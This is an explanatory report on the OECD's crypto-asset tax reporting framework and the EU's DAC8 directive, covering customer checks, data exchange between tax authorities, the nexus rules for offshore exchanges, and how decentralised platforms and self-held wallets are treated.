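The OECD's list of totals contains no year-end balance, so the report doesn't show what Marta still has on the exchange. Journalists often write that exchanges report balances under CARF, perhaps because people confuse it with the CRS. An official could work out that Marta has 1 BTC and 10.1 ETH left by subtracting what went out from what came in, but only because her account started the year empty. For an account with an opening balance, the same calculation gives only the change over the year.

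The gap is larger when a customer brings in crypto from elsewhere. Suppose Paul deposits 1 BTC that he bought on another platform and sells it a week later for €70,000. His exchange reports the €70,000 sale and a transfer to him at the market value on the day of the deposit, say €68,000. The report does not include what he paid, so it would be the same whether he bought the bitcoin years ago for €300 and gained €69,700, or bought it last month for €75,000 and lost €5,000.

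Subtracting the €68,000 from the €70,000 would be a mistake, because moving an asset between accounts doesn't normally reset its cost for tax purposes. The authority may have a report from the platform where Paul bought the bitcoin, if he bought it after CARF took effect and the platform had to report. Otherwise it has to ask him for proof of what he paid, which it can do because it knows he sold €70,000 of bitcoin. But it can't simply send him a tax bill, the way it might when an employer reports a salary.

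Some reported disposals may not be taxable. The OECD tells providers to report wrapping as an exchange, whether or not the customer's country treats it as taxable. Wrapping means exchanging an asset for a token that represents it on another blockchain, usually so that the owner can use it there. The same rule applies when a staking service gives customers a tradable token in return for the assets they lock up. But if a customer hands over bitcoin as collateral for a loan, and the provider knows this, the provider reports a transfer. A tax authority that treated every reported disposal as a sale would send letters to people who owe nothing.

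### Checking who the customer is

Most of the identity information comes from the customer's self-certification. It must contain the customer's name, home address, date of birth, tax residence and, in most cases, a taxpayer number for each country due to receive the data. The customer must sign or otherwise affirm it, which can be done in an online form. The exchange may fill in what it already knows, except the country of tax residence, which the customer must supply. A customer resident in two countries must name both, and both may then receive the report.

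The exchange must check the self-certification against its other information, including the documents it collected under anti-money-laundering law. If Claire claims to be resident in Dubai but her identity documents give an address in Lyon, the exchange can't carry out transactions for her until it gets a corrected form, or a reasonable explanation with supporting documents. In the OECD's example, a customer explains such a mismatch by showing a diplomatic passport. The exchange only has to notice what a reasonably careful person would question and doesn't have to study other countries' tax laws, so a false statement that agrees with the customer's documents may well go undetected.

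New customers have to provide the self-certification when they sign up, or at the time of the transaction if they use the service only once. The exchange has 12 months from the date the rules take effect to get one from every existing customer, although it may reuse one it collected for the CRS if the form contains everything CARF requires. This requirement for existing customers is stricter than the CRS procedure for older bank accounts, where the bank can search its files for signs of foreign residence instead.

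If the exchange later learns that Claire has moved from France to Spain, it can keep treating her as a French resident for up to 90 days while it asks for a new form or proof that the old one is still correct. If she provides neither, it must treat her as resident in both countries.

When the customer is a company or trust, the exchange may also have to identify its controlling persons, the people who ultimately own or control it. For a company, this often means anyone who holds more than a set share, such as 25%. If Marta trades through a company that only holds crypto, the exchange reports both the company and Marta. It doesn't have to identify the owners of an ordinary business, such as a bakery with some savings in bitcoin, if less than half of the business's income and assets are passive. The exchange also doesn't have to report customers that are listed companies, governments or most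 types of financial institution.

When several providers are involved in the same trade, such as a broker and the exchange where it places the order, they can agree by contract that one of them will do the checks for all. Each remains responsible if the checks are poor.

An exchange treats a customer as reportable only from the date its checks identify them as such, so a customer who wants to avoid being reported might ignore requests for a self-certification. The OECD therefore requires countries to adopt "strong measures" to ensure that exchanges get valid self-certifications. Each country can choose its own measures. The OECD suggests refusing transactions without a valid form, imposing significant penalties on customers or providers, or withholding tax from the transactions.

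Under DAC8, the EU directive that turns CARF into EU law, an exchange must send two reminders if a customer doesn't answer its first request for information. If the customer still hasn't supplied the information and at least 60 days have passed, the exchange must block them from carrying out reportable transactions. Blocking transactions probably works better than fining the customer, because an exchange can block an account immediately, while a tax authority may struggle to fine someone who lives abroad and whose tax residence it doesn't know. It doesn't address customers who give false information, for whom the OECD wants countries to have a specific penalty for false self-certifications.

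### From the exchange to the home authority

Each country sets its own deadline for providers to report. Its tax authority then sorts the reports by the customers' countries of residence, as it does under the CRS, and has until nine months after the end of the year to send the data on. Data on 2026 transactions are therefore due by the end of September 2027.

The data are sent as an XML file, a text file that labels each item so a computer can read it. *Crypto‑Asset Reporting Framework XML Schema (July 2025)* (2025), the OECD's user guide to the format, explains that it was designed mainly for exchanges between tax administrations. Countries may also let providers use it for their own reports, which saves converting the data later. A shared format matters because an authority may receive files from dozens of countries and has to match them to its own taxpayers by computer.

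Taxpayer numbers make this matching much easier, since many people share a name and addresses go out of date. Some countries may also offer an online identity service. A customer who claims to live in such a country logs in to the government's website, which confirms who they are and gives the exchange a unique code. When the report arrives, that country's tax authority can use the code to find the right taxpayer.

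Two countries also need a legal basis for exchanging the data. Most can use an existing treaty, the Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, together with the multilateral agreement that the OECD published in 2023. The agreement takes effect between two countries only once each has confirmed that it has the necessary laws and data protection in place and has listed the other as a country with which it wants to exchange data. A country could therefore sign the agreement and still send nothing to many of the other signatories.

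Both countries must also have rules in force for the year the data covers. If one country's rules apply from 2026 and another's from 2027, neither has to send the other data for 2026, although the first may choose to. Some countries send data without receiving any, for instance because they have no income tax and so no use for it.

Tax authorities normally send the files through the OECD's Common Transmission System, which they already use for other confidential tax information. The sender encrypts each file with the receiving authority's public key, and only the receiving authority has the private key that opens it. If the receiving authority finds an apparent error, such as a taxpayer number that belongs to someone else, it notifies the country that sent the data. That country should reply within 90 days and use its own law to get the provider to correct the report.

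### Theft and violence

A CARF file lists people's names and home addresses with the value of the crypto they have bought, sold and moved. One objection is that criminals who obtained such a file could use it to choose their victims. Crypto owners are in some ways easier to rob than people with money in a bank, because an attacker can force them to send crypto from a self-held wallet on the spot, and no bank can stop or reverse the payment. The file's total for transfers to unidentified wallets would also help an attacker find people who are likely to have a self-held wallet.

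In January 2025 kidnappers in France abducted David Balland, a co-founder of the wallet maker Ledger, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom in crypto. Balland was well known in the industry, so the case doesn't show that his attackers needed leaked data. But leaks do happen. Coinbase disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support workers to copy customer records, including names, home addresses and account balances. In 2019 hackers took records on millions of people from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, including data that other countries had sent under the CRS. None of these cases involved data exchanged under CARF, since the first exchanges are not due until 2027.

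The OECD responds mainly by setting conditions for tax authorities. The treaty limits who may see the data and allows its use only for tax purposes. An authority has to follow recognised information security standards, vet its staff, give access only to those who need it, log that access, and penalise misuse. It must report any breach immediately to the OECD's secretariat, which warns the other countries. They can then stop sending data to the country concerned. A country whose protections are inadequate from the start may have to send data without receiving any.

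These safeguards are sensible, but they leave some of the risk. Cutting off a country after a breach protects future data but doesn't help the people whose addresses have already leaked. The agreement also binds only the tax authorities, so security at the exchanges depends on other laws and on the exchanges' own competence. Much of the risk at the exchanges would exist without CARF, though, because anti-money-laundering law already requires them to know who their customers are. For a customer who lives abroad, CARF adds at least two more copies of the information, one at the tax authority that collects the report and one at each authority that receives it.

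The OECD's decision to leave wallet addresses out of the routine reports limits what a thief could learn from one of these copies. A thief who had an address could look up on the blockchain how much its owner has today. The report would reveal that Marta moved €30,000 of ether to an outside wallet last year, but not whether she still has it.

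## Offshore platforms and which country can require a report

A crypto exchange can have its legal seat in one country, its managers in a second and its customers in fifty others. Under CARF, a country can require a report only if the exchange has a qualifying link to it, called a nexus. Having customers in a country doesn't create a nexus, so an exchange that keeps its company, managers and offices out of participating countries can serve residents of those countries without having to report them.

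### The ranking of links

A provider has to report in a country that has adopted the rules if it has any of four links to that country. The OECD ranks the links from strongest to weakest:

1. **Tax residence.** The company or person is resident there for tax.
2. **Incorporation.** The company exists under that country's law. It must also have legal personality there, which means roughly that it can own property and go to court in its own name, or have a duty to file tax or information returns there.
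3. **Management.** Someone manages the company from there. This can be the place where top managers take the main decisions or any other place of management.
4. **Regular place of business.** The company or person has a main office, another regular office or a branch there.

Only the tests of tax residence and a regular place of business apply to a provider who is an individual. According to the OECD's commentary, the extra condition for incorporation is meant to ensure that the tax authority can enforce the duty to report. If a business had merely chosen a country's law for its founding documents, the authority might have nobody to pursue.

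Countries may word the links differently in their guidance. HMRC's *The nexus rules*, for example, describes the third link as central management and control in the UK, which seems narrower than the OECD's "any other place of management". HMRC's version also adds little, because UK law already treats most such companies as tax resident in the UK.

A country can require a report on trades made through a branch located there, even if the firm has a stronger link to another country and reports its other trades to that country. A branch is an office that a country regulates as a branch or otherwise regulates separately from the rest of the firm.

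### Relief for reports made in a partner jurisdiction

Without relief, a provider with links to four countries would have to report the same trades four times. CARF frees a provider from reporting in one country if it reports in a partner jurisdiction to which it has a stronger link. A partner jurisdiction is a country that has equivalent rules and is on the first country's published list. The provider must carry out both the customer checks and the reporting there.

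If a provider has the same link to two countries, such as tax residence, it can choose which one to report to and notify the other. A provider with offices in two countries can make the same choice, but only if it has none of the three stronger links to a participating country.

A provider is excused from reporting only if the country with the stronger link has equivalent rules. Otherwise, it could use a strong link to a country without CARF to avoid reporting altogether. Suppose an exchange is resident for tax in such a country but has its main office in London. If only the strength of the link mattered, the UK could not require a report, and no tax authority would receive one. Because the other country is not a partner jurisdiction, the exchange has to report to HMRC. The ranking therefore applies only among countries that have adopted the rules.

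One weakness is that a country can adopt equivalent rules but do little to enforce them, as some do under the CRS. An exchange that can choose its tax residence could pick a partner jurisdiction where enforcement is lax. If it didn't report properly there, it would lose its relief from reporting in other countries, but only after those countries found out.

### A worked case with staggered start dates

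Countries are adopting CARF at different times, so the right place to report can change from year to year. Suppose an exchange called Tern is incorporated in country A, is managed from country B and has a branch in country C. None of the three treats it as resident for tax. Tern has 500,000 customers, of whom 20,000 trade through the branch. Country C has applied CARF since 1 January 2026, country B will apply it from 1 January 2027, and country A from 1 January 2028. Each country lists the others as partners once they join.

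| Year of the trades | Countries with rules in force | Who receives Tern's report | Deadline for sending the data abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | C | C receives all trades, or only the branch's trades under a transitional option | End of September 2027 |
| 2027 | B and C | B receives all trades except the branch's; C receives the branch's | End of September 2028 |
| 2028 | A, B and C | A receives all trades except the branch's; C receives the branch's | End of September 2029 |

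In 2026 the branch is Tern's only link to a participating country. The OECD's answers to questions about CARF say that a firm in this position should report all its trades to the branch's country, including those of customers who have never dealt with the branch. But under an exception for the first years, while countries are still joining, Tern needs to report only the trades made through the branch, unless country C has decided otherwise. As written, this exception covers only branches, so a firm with an ordinary office in country C would presumably have to report everything from the start.

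The exception could leave out most of Tern's customers. If Claire, the French resident, opened her account on Tern's main website, France may receive nothing about her 2026 trades, even though Tern is already reporting other customers to country C.

The gap closes when country B joins, because management is a stronger link than a place of business. Tern must then report Claire's 2027 trades to country B, which sends them to France if the two countries have an exchange agreement in effect. A year later Tern must report to country A instead, because incorporation is a stronger link than management. Throughout, the branch continues to report its own trades to country C, and Tern doesn't have to report them to any other country. If country B left country A off its list of partners, Tern would have to report its non-branch trades to both.

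### An exchange with no link to a participating country

Another exchange, Petrel, is incorporated, managed and staffed in a country that has not adopted CARF. It has no office or branch elsewhere. Its website is available in French, and it has 100,000 customers in France, including Claire. Petrel doesn't have to report any of them under CARF.

The only link that might seem to apply is a regular place of business, but the OECD says that "the sole existence of a customer base" in a country does not amount to one. This leaves some uncertainty about firms that have slightly more than customers, such as a few sales staff who work from home in Lyon. A French tax inspector might well argue that those staff give the firm a regular place of business in France.

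The OECD doesn't explain why it left customers out, but enforcement is a likely reason. A tax authority can inspect an office or fine a company with a local bank account. It has far less power over a firm whose only local presence is a website. The drawback is that a provider can influence whether it must report by choosing where to base its company and staff.

### How far the EU's rules reach

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, tried to close this gap with its proposal for DAC8. The proposal required non-EU operators with users in the EU to register in a member state and report, according to Kluwer International Tax Blog's *The DAC8 Proposal and the Future of Crypto-Asset Reporting* (2023). Simmons & Simmons' *DAC8* explains that the purpose was to make sure firms gained nothing by moving offshore.

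Many descriptions of DAC8 still present this as the law. For example, Cipollini (2024), in *DAC8 and Extraterritoriality*, writes that the directive is broader than CARF because it applies to non-EU operators with reportable users in the EU. But the text that member governments adopted in October 2023, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2023/2226* (2023), is narrower. It imposes the duty on a provider in three situations:

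- the provider has authorisation under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), the EU's licensing law for crypto businesses, or may offer crypto services after notifying a member state;
- it has one of the four CARF links to a member state;
- it carries out trades through a branch in a member state.

Having customers in the EU is not on the list. In *Crypto asset services* (2025), the law firm Loyens & Loeff also reads the directive as requiring a provider to report only if it has a nexus with the EU. Ilieva (2026) writes in *DAC8’s Rollout Across the European Union* that providers "might need to report" if they serve EU residents, but the conditions she then lists don't include customers.

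The narrower reading is more convincing, so Petrel probably has no duty under DAC8 either. The detailed rules require a crypto-asset operator, the directive's name for a provider without MiCA authorisation, to register in a member state to which it has one of the four links, or where it has a branch. An operator with neither has no member state to register in. The broader reading does have some support. One article, which doesn't mention links, requires member states to make operators register "within the Union", and member states must also tell the Commission about operators that have EU users but have failed to register.

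In practice, the EU reaches foreign exchanges mainly through MiCA. An exchange that wants to serve EU customers must establish itself in the EU and get authorisation, which obliges it to report. The longest transitional period for existing firms ran for 18 months, from 30 December 2024 to mid-2026. Loyens & Loeff expects nearly all providers reporting in the Netherlands to be firms that MiCA already regulates.

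MiCA has an exception, often called reverse solicitation, for customers who approach a foreign firm entirely on their own initiative. If Claire finds Petrel herself and asks to open an account, Petrel can serve her without authorisation. The EU's securities regulator interprets the exception narrowly, so a firm that advertises to EU customers or pays influencers to do so can't rely on it. Petrel's French website could also weaken its claim to the exception.

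DAC8 has no such exception. EY (2022) noted that, under the proposal, firms serving EU customers only by reverse solicitation might count as crypto-asset operators and so have to report. Under the adopted text, whether a firm must report depends on its links. If Petrel were managed from Madrid, it would have to report Claire however she had found it. With no link, it can lawfully serve her without reporting anything.

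An operator that has a link but no MiCA authorisation registers in a single member state, even if it has links to several. It gives its name, addresses, websites and taxpayer numbers, and lists the member states where its users live. Under rules similar to CARF's partner relief, it doesn't have to report in the EU if it already reports in a qualifying non-EU country. The Commission must normally first decide that the data from that country match what DAC8 requires, but this decision isn't needed if CARF becomes an official international minimum standard. Firms with MiCA authorisation can't use this relief, except for trades through a branch abroad.

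### Penalties for providers that do not report

When a registered operator fails to report, the member state sends it two reminders. If the operator still doesn't report, the member state must revoke its registration between 30 and 90 days after the second reminder. The operator can register again only if it gives assurances that it will comply, including by filing its overdue reports. As a last resort, member states should try to coordinate to stop it from operating in the EU.

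Each member state sets its own fines, which must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Commission had proposed minimum fines, which Cipollini gives as €50,000 for a company with a turnover below €6 million, €150,000 for a larger one, €20,000 for an individual, and up to €500,000 for a multinational. Businesses objected that these amounts were too harsh for small firms, and some commentators thought the EU had no power to set them. The Council dropped the minimums. In the Netherlands, according to Loyens & Loeff, a provider can be fined up to €1,030,000 if it acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

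In the UK, HMRC can fine a provider up to £300 per user for reports that are late, inaccurate, incomplete or unverified, so a firm with 100,000 reportable users could be fined up to £30 million. The UK maximum passes the Dutch one at roughly 3,000 users. A fine that grows with the number of users probably deters large exchanges better, since the largest ones can earn €1 million in a few hours.

### Collecting a fine abroad

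All these penalties work only if the authority can make the provider pay. Cipollini examines what happens when a provider has no assets in the member state that fined it. His reading of who must report is too broad, but the problem he describes is real for any operator with a weak link to the EU, such as a company incorporated in Estonia that keeps its staff and money elsewhere.

The member state could ask the country where the money is to collect the fine, but tax treaties may not cover the request. The Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters, which most countries will use to exchange CARF data, provides for help in collecting "tax claims", and a fine counts as one only if it relates to an amount of tax. An exchange that fails to report its customers may owe no tax itself, so the fine falls outside the convention. The OECD's model for tax treaties between two countries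 has the same limitation. Cipollini suggests widening both definitions, but many governments would have to agree, and until they do, such a fine may have little effect.

Revoking a registration is easier because the member state needs no help from abroad. But a firm willing to break the law can keep operating without one, and revocation has no effect on a firm that never registered.

### Other ways to reach an offshore exchange

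Governments have had some success against offshore exchanges. Most of the known cases concern licensing or money laundering, because CARF is too new to have led to any.

The United States has gone furthest in acting against offshore platforms. Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, had long claimed to have no headquarters, but that didn't protect it. In November 2023 it pleaded guilty to US charges that included running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion. But the United States had unusual advantages, including criminal law, the importance of the dollar and a founder willing to come to Seattle and plead guilty. A smaller country trying to enforce a tax-reporting rule would have much less leverage.

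A country can also put pressure on an exchange through banks and payment companies, because most customers buy crypto with ordinary money and eventually convert it back. In June 2021 the UK's financial regulator warned that a Binance company had no permission to carry out regulated business in the country. Within weeks Barclays stopped its customers from paying Binance by card, and Binance suspended deposits through the main European system for euro transfers.

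Customers can easily get around such a restriction by buying bitcoin on a licensed exchange and sending it to the offshore one. But the licensed exchange reports the transfer, so if Claire does this, France will know how much she sent and can ask her about it.

A government can also order internet providers to block an exchange's website. Cipollini is sceptical, because users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN) and the exchange can move to a new web address. India's experience is more encouraging. In December 2023 its anti-money-laundering agency sent notices to nine offshore exchanges, including Binance and KuCoin, for operating without registration, and asked for their websites to be blocked. Apple and Google removed the apps from their Indian stores the following month. KuCoin and Binance both registered within months, and Binance paid a fine of about $2.25 million.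 Many users could probably have found a way around the block, but a large exchange loses a lot of ordinary customers if its app disappears, so even an imperfect block can work. Blocking would have less effect on a small exchange whose customers chose it because it doesn't report.

Cipollini's other proposals include a ban on trading with blacklisted operators, modelled on American financial sanctions. He expects the EU's rules on the free movement of capital to allow the ban, since the Court of Justice has accepted restrictions where a non-EU country doesn't exchange tax information. EU residents who broke the ban would get a warning letter and then, for repeated violations, a fine based on the value of their trades. The ban would be hard to enforce because the authority lacks information about who is trading on the blacklisted exchange.

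He also suggests a withholding tax on payments from EU firms to operators that don't comply. The model is the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, under which foreign banks that refuse to report their American customers lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. This threat worked because banks around the world hold American securities. Petrel gets its money mainly from individual customers and may receive almost nothing from EU firms, so a withholding tax would hurt it much less.

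Tax authorities can also request customer information from the exchange's home country or from a local business. In 2022 a US court allowed the IRS to demand records from M.Y. Safra Bank about customers of SFOX, a crypto broker that had used the bank's services. SFOX was an American company, but the same approach could work for a foreign exchange if the tax authority can find a local bank where the exchange has an account and that knows who the customers are. A request to another government requires an agreement with that government and usually some idea of which customers to ask about.

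Pressure on the host country is slower but could solve more of the problem. In 2009 Switzerland agreed to hand over details of about 4,450 accounts that Americans held at the bank UBS, after the United States threatened the bank's American business. Cipollini proposes that the EU blacklist countries that refuse to help collect fines, and that member states then tax payments to them more heavily or limit tax deductions for business with them. The EU would probably do better to use the same pressure to get these countries to adopt CARF. Petrel's own government could then inspect it, fine it and take away its licence, and France would no longer need to collect anything from abroad.

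### Whether strict rules push customers offshore

A common objection is that reporting rules drive customers to exchanges that don't report. The tax authority then can no longer find people it could have found before, and honest local exchanges lose business.

The best-known example is India, which in July 2022 began to require a 1% tax deduction on most sales of crypto, on top of a 30% tax on gains. The Esya Centre, an Indian think tank, estimated in 2023 that as many as five million users had moved their trading offshore as a result. Even if the true figure is much lower, the episode shows that crypto customers can move quickly. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to reporting, because the 1% deduction takes money from every sale, even those made at a loss, and quickly uses up frequent traders' capital. A report to the tax authority barely affects customers who declare their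 gains, so those who don't intend to declare them have the most reason to leave.

The EU originally replied that providers "will have nothing to gain from leaving the EU" because the rules would apply wherever a provider was located, according to a set of questions and answers on the DAC8 proposal published by IEU Monitoring. That argument became much weaker when the Council adopted the narrower text. An exchange that leaves can now avoid reporting, but it gives up the right to seek customers in the EU, which is a major loss for a large exchange.

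Customers also take a risk when they move to a lightly regulated exchange. FTX, based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers about $8 billion. Someone with a large undeclared gain may accept that risk, but most people have little reason to.

Exchanges that want to avoid reporting now have fewer countries to operate from. By March 2026, according to the European Commission's *DAC8*, 76 members of the Global Forum had announced that they would exchange data under CARF. They include the Cayman Islands, where Cayman Finance has been telling crypto businesses to prepare. But each country that joins makes staying out more profitable for the rest, because those exchanges have fewer alternatives, so the last few countries may be the hardest to persuade.

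## Decentralised platforms and self-held wallets

CARF depends on a business that can see a customer's trades and ask for the customer's name. On a decentralised exchange there may be no such business, and no company holds the assets in a self-held wallet. For decentralised exchanges, the OECD looks for a person who controls the platform and requires them to report. For self-held wallets, it relies on what exchanges can see when crypto moves into or out of the exchange.

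### How a decentralised trade works

Suppose Claire, the French resident from the earlier examples, has 30,000 units of a dollar stablecoin in a self-held wallet and wants to swap them for ether. On a typical decentralised exchange, she would do this as follows.

1. She opens the exchange's website and connects her wallet. The site can now read her blockchain address, but it doesn't ask for her name.
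2. She enters the amount, and the site looks up the price in a pool of stablecoins and ether. Other users have supplied these assets in return for a share of the trading fees.
3. She approves the trade with her private key, and her wallet sends the signed instruction to the blockchain's network.
4. Validators add the instruction to the ledger. This triggers a smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. It moves her stablecoins into the pool and sends ether to her address.

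The smart contract sets the price by formula. In one common design, the product of the two amounts in the pool must stay the same. If the pool has 1,000 ether and 3 million stablecoins, that product is 3 billion. Claire's payment raises the stablecoins to 3.03 million, so the ether has to fall to about 990.1. She receives the other 9.9 ether at an average price of about 3,030 stablecoins each, ignoring fees.

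The ledger shows the exact amounts and time of this trade, which is more detail than a CARF report would give, but it doesn't show Claire's name.

Several groups have some connection with Claire's trade. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) lists signs that such people may control a platform. The table applies these signs to the five groups closest to the trade.

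| Group | Connection with the trade | Signs of control |
|---|---|---|
| Coders | They wrote the smart contract | They still decide how the platform develops; contributing code is not enough |
| Website operator | It runs the page where Claire trades | It shapes how users reach the smart contract |
| Holders of administrator keys | They can change, replace or pause the smart contract | They can do so on their own, especially if they haven't disclosed it |
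| Voters | They hold tokens that carry votes on fees and changes to the code | A few of them hold most of the votes, or so few vote that a small group decides |
| Fee recipients | They earn money from the trade | Specific people receive the platform's fees; returns spread widely among passive token holders don't count |

None of these people needs to know who Claire is. The website is also optional, since a user with some technical skill can send instructions directly to the smart contract.

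### The control-or-sufficient-influence test

Under CARF, a person counts as making a trading platform available only to the extent that they have control or sufficient influence over it. The OECD took this test from FATF's *Updated Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Virtual Assets* (2021). In FATF's view, a program cannot be a virtual asset service provider (VASP), but its creators, owners or operators can be if they keep control or sufficient influence over it. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *New FATF guidance released on virtual assets and virtual asset service providers*, merely publishing software should not make someone a VASP.

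Law firms' summaries by Reed Smith (2021) and, on Cayman Finance's website, by Walkers give the main factors:

- whether someone has control or sufficient influence over the assets or over part of the program;
- whether they have a continuing business relationship with users, even if a smart contract or a voting system carries it out;
- whether they profit from the service;
- whether they can set or change its parameters, such as fees.

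The FATF doesn't say how much influence is "sufficient". Its 2026 report adds many more signs of control but still lets each country choose its own criteria.

The OECD added its own condition that the person's control or influence must be of a kind "allowing it to comply with the due diligence and reporting obligations". EY takes this to mean that a platform is covered only if someone has enough control over it to comply. The condition matters because a person might be able to change a platform's fees but have no way to ask its users who they are.

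The OECD lets countries defer the control test for decentralised finance until it issues further guidance. This option appears in the same answer in which it confirmed that services without custody can fall under CARF. The tax software company Taxbit dates this update to 30 July 2025, and KPMG (2025) attributed the option to continuing work at the FATF and elsewhere. In a country that defers the test, a decentralised platform may not have to report for now, even if someone clearly controls it.

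The OECD kept the option when it updated its answers in December 2025. The FATF's July 2026 report is the sort of development the OECD was waiting for, although it isn't binding.

The UK already seems to be applying the test. In *Assessing Control or Significant Influence*, HMRC, the UK tax authority, tells providers and officials to use the FATF's 2021 criteria and its worked examples from 2023 and 2024. HMRC doesn't mention a deferral there, so British platforms would be unwise to count on one.

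### Three platforms

Suppose a company in London runs an exchange's website, can change the trading fee and keeps part of it. The company is a reporting provider, because its case is close to the example in HMRC's guidance where an owner markets its software as decentralised. It can collect self-certifications by making users sign up before they trade.

The company's obligations are less clear for people who bypass its website. It sets the fee on their trades too, but has no contact with them. Since the OECD's test applies only "to the extent" that someone has the necessary control, the company could argue that it has to report only trades made through the site. HMRC might reply that the company should change the smart contract to reject unknown addresses, if it can.

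The second platform has no company behind it. Seven people hold administrator keys, and any four of them can replace the smart contract or change the fees. The FATF thinks officials can reasonably identify such keyholders as controllers. If the seven object that they only carry out decisions made by thousands of voters, an official would have to look at who decides the votes. In one of the FATF's examples, fewer than 1% of the wallets hold a majority, and small holders often delegate their votes to larger ones.

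The keyholders would have a better defence if their only power were to pause the smart contract during a cyberattack. The FATF says emergency powers that a platform openly discloses may or may not amount to control.

Voters on such a platform often form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by voting with tokens. Lawyers writing for Cayman Finance argue that a DAO can't be a reporting provider because it is neither an individual nor an entity. In June 2023, however, a US federal judge held that the Ooki DAO was a "person" under US commodities law and fined it over $643,000. The founders of the trading platform bZeroX had handed it to the DAO and advertised the move as a way to avoid regulation, while keeping much of the control through their tokens. The ruling is a weak precedent because it was a default judgment, made after nobody appeared for the DAO.

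On the third platform, nobody can change the code. There are no administrator keys or votes, and all the fees go to the users who supply the pool. Because nobody controls the platform, nobody has to report. The Cayman Finance guide adds that it is hard to see which country's rules would apply to a truly decentralised exchange.

But a person who runs a website that gives access to this code might still have to report. HMRC defines a trading platform as any software that lets users make exchanges "either partially or in their entirety". A website that prepares the trade for the user's signature arguably does part of this, and its operator has full control over the site. In December 2025, a working group advising Japan's financial regulator concluded that providers of such websites and apps may need some regulation.

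The OECD dropped such websites from the examples in its 2022 draft, which suggests that their operators need not report. HMRC's wording probably favours making them report, though another country could reasonably disagree.

### Shared control across countries

The seven keyholders may live in different countries. HMRC says that a group can have control by acting together, wherever its members are, and that each member is then a reporting provider. As with a broker and an exchange, the members can leave the customer checks to one of them, but the others remain responsible for them. The OECD also lets countries allow someone else to file a report in the provider's name.

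Suppose two of the keyholders live in the UK, one in France and four in countries that have not adopted CARF. If each is tax resident and works only where they live, HMRC and the French authority may both receive reports of the same trades. This is because the relief for partner jurisdictions applies only when a single provider has links to several countries, and each keyholder would be a separate provider with a link to one. The other four keyholders have no duty to report.

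In principle, a single keyholder in a participating country could bring the platform's trades under CARF. But a keyholder can't change the smart contract alone, and may be unable to comply if the others refuse to help. At HMRC's maximum of £300 per user, a British keyholder on a platform with 10,000 reportable users could in theory be fined £3 million. Resigning would be the obvious way to avoid that risk. Working for free might not help, since a service without fees can still be a business, as the lawyers writing for Cayman Finance point out.

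### Whether the test can work

The argument for the control test has three premises: someone has influence over the platform, the authorities can find that person, and that person can collect users' tax identities. If all three are true, a decentralised exchange can report much as Coinbase does.

The FATF found that platforms that call themselves decentralised often still have someone in control, through administrator keys, concentrated votes or power over upgrades. Users had about $87 billion deposited in decentralised finance in May 2026. An estimated 20 platforms account for more than 70% of it, so officials could cover much of the market by examining those 20.

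Controllers can give up their powers to avoid reporting, which limits what a reporting duty can achieve. They can destroy the keys, and because the code is usually public, anyone can copy it and release a version that nobody controls. But if nobody can change the code, nobody can fix a mistake in it, and mistakes can be expensive. In April 2026 attackers took about $292 million from a platform called KelpDAO by exploiting a design flaw. Keeping the keys is also risky. In the same month, other attackers stole $285 million from Drift Protocol after tricking keyholders into approving transactions in advance. Large platforms will probably keep some form of control for a while, but a reporting duty gives them one more reason to drop it.

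Identifying the controllers is harder than showing that they exist. An official may see from the ledger that a few addresses decide every vote but not know who owns them. One person can also spread votes over many wallets. If supervisors have tried all reasonable means of identifying the controllers and failed, the FATF advises them to use the measures it recommends for platforms that nobody controls.

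Governments have made little progress so far. Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered the FATF's 2026 survey, 132 had not identified any platform in their territory that its standards would cover. Four had licensing or registration requirements for such platforms, and two had licensed or registered one. 21 Analytics, a compliance software company, reports that only one jurisdiction had taken enforcement action. But only 26 had assessed the risks of decentralised finance, so many have hardly looked, and some presumably have few such platforms to find. The figures therefore don't show that controllers can't be found. A platform with a company, a website and paid staff shouldn't be hard to trace, but anonymous keyholders may be.

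The last premise is that the controller can collect tax identities by getting a self-certification from each user and checking it. DerivaDex, a platform in Bermuda that doesn't hold its customers' funds, already does much of the identity checking by paying another company to verify their identity documents, faces and addresses. This shows that the checks are technically possible, but DerivaDex's licence limits it to 1,000 active users, so its example isn't evidence that a large platform could make them without losing its customers.

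A controller could also build the check into the smart contract. After checking Claire's documents, a verification company would link a digital credential to her blockchain address, and the contract would reject trades from any address without one. A French working group on smart contracts suggested a version in which users prove that the check took place without revealing their information to everyone on the blockchain. That would work for a money-laundering check, but for CARF someone would still need to keep Claire's name and taxpayer number. Once the platform had linked those details to her address, it could calculate most of the report from the public ledger.

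A controller who can change the fees but not the rest of the code can't make the smart contract require a credential. Many platforms also have no existing identity checks. Global Digital Finance, an industry body, warned the OECD in 2022 that collecting customer information might be completely new to decentralised exchanges in countries that had not applied the FATF's standards.

The OECD's condition that controllers must be able to comply is fair to people with limited powers, but it also benefits platforms designed so that nobody can ask for names. HMRC's example seems to make this kind of avoidance harder, because it treats control over the software's parameters, together with profit, as enough. The test should work for companies that run popular websites, but it can't cover code that nobody controls. For platforms in between, much depends on how thoroughly officials investigate.

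### The American broker rule and its repeal

The United States tried to avoid the question of who controls the smart contract. In November 2021 Congress widened the tax definition of a broker to include anyone paid to regularly provide a service "effectuating transfers of digital assets" for others. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued rules for exchanges that hold customers' assets in mid-2024, and a separate rule for decentralised trading on 27 December 2024.

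The Treasury divided decentralised trading into three layers: the website or app, the smart contracts, and the blockchain. It treated only businesses that ran the website or app as brokers. For sales from 2027, they would have had to collect customers' names and taxpayer numbers and report the proceeds to the IRS. The Treasury estimated that the rule would cover 650 to 875 businesses and up to 2.6 million taxpayers.

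This approach had a practical advantage over the control test, since a website usually has an identifiable operator who can add a sign-up form. But users could avoid reporting by sending their trades directly to the smart contract.

The Treasury argued that people who trade on decentralised platforms owe the same taxes as other investors and that the IRS needed the same information about them. Without the rule, customers could avoid reporting by moving from an ordinary exchange to a decentralised one.

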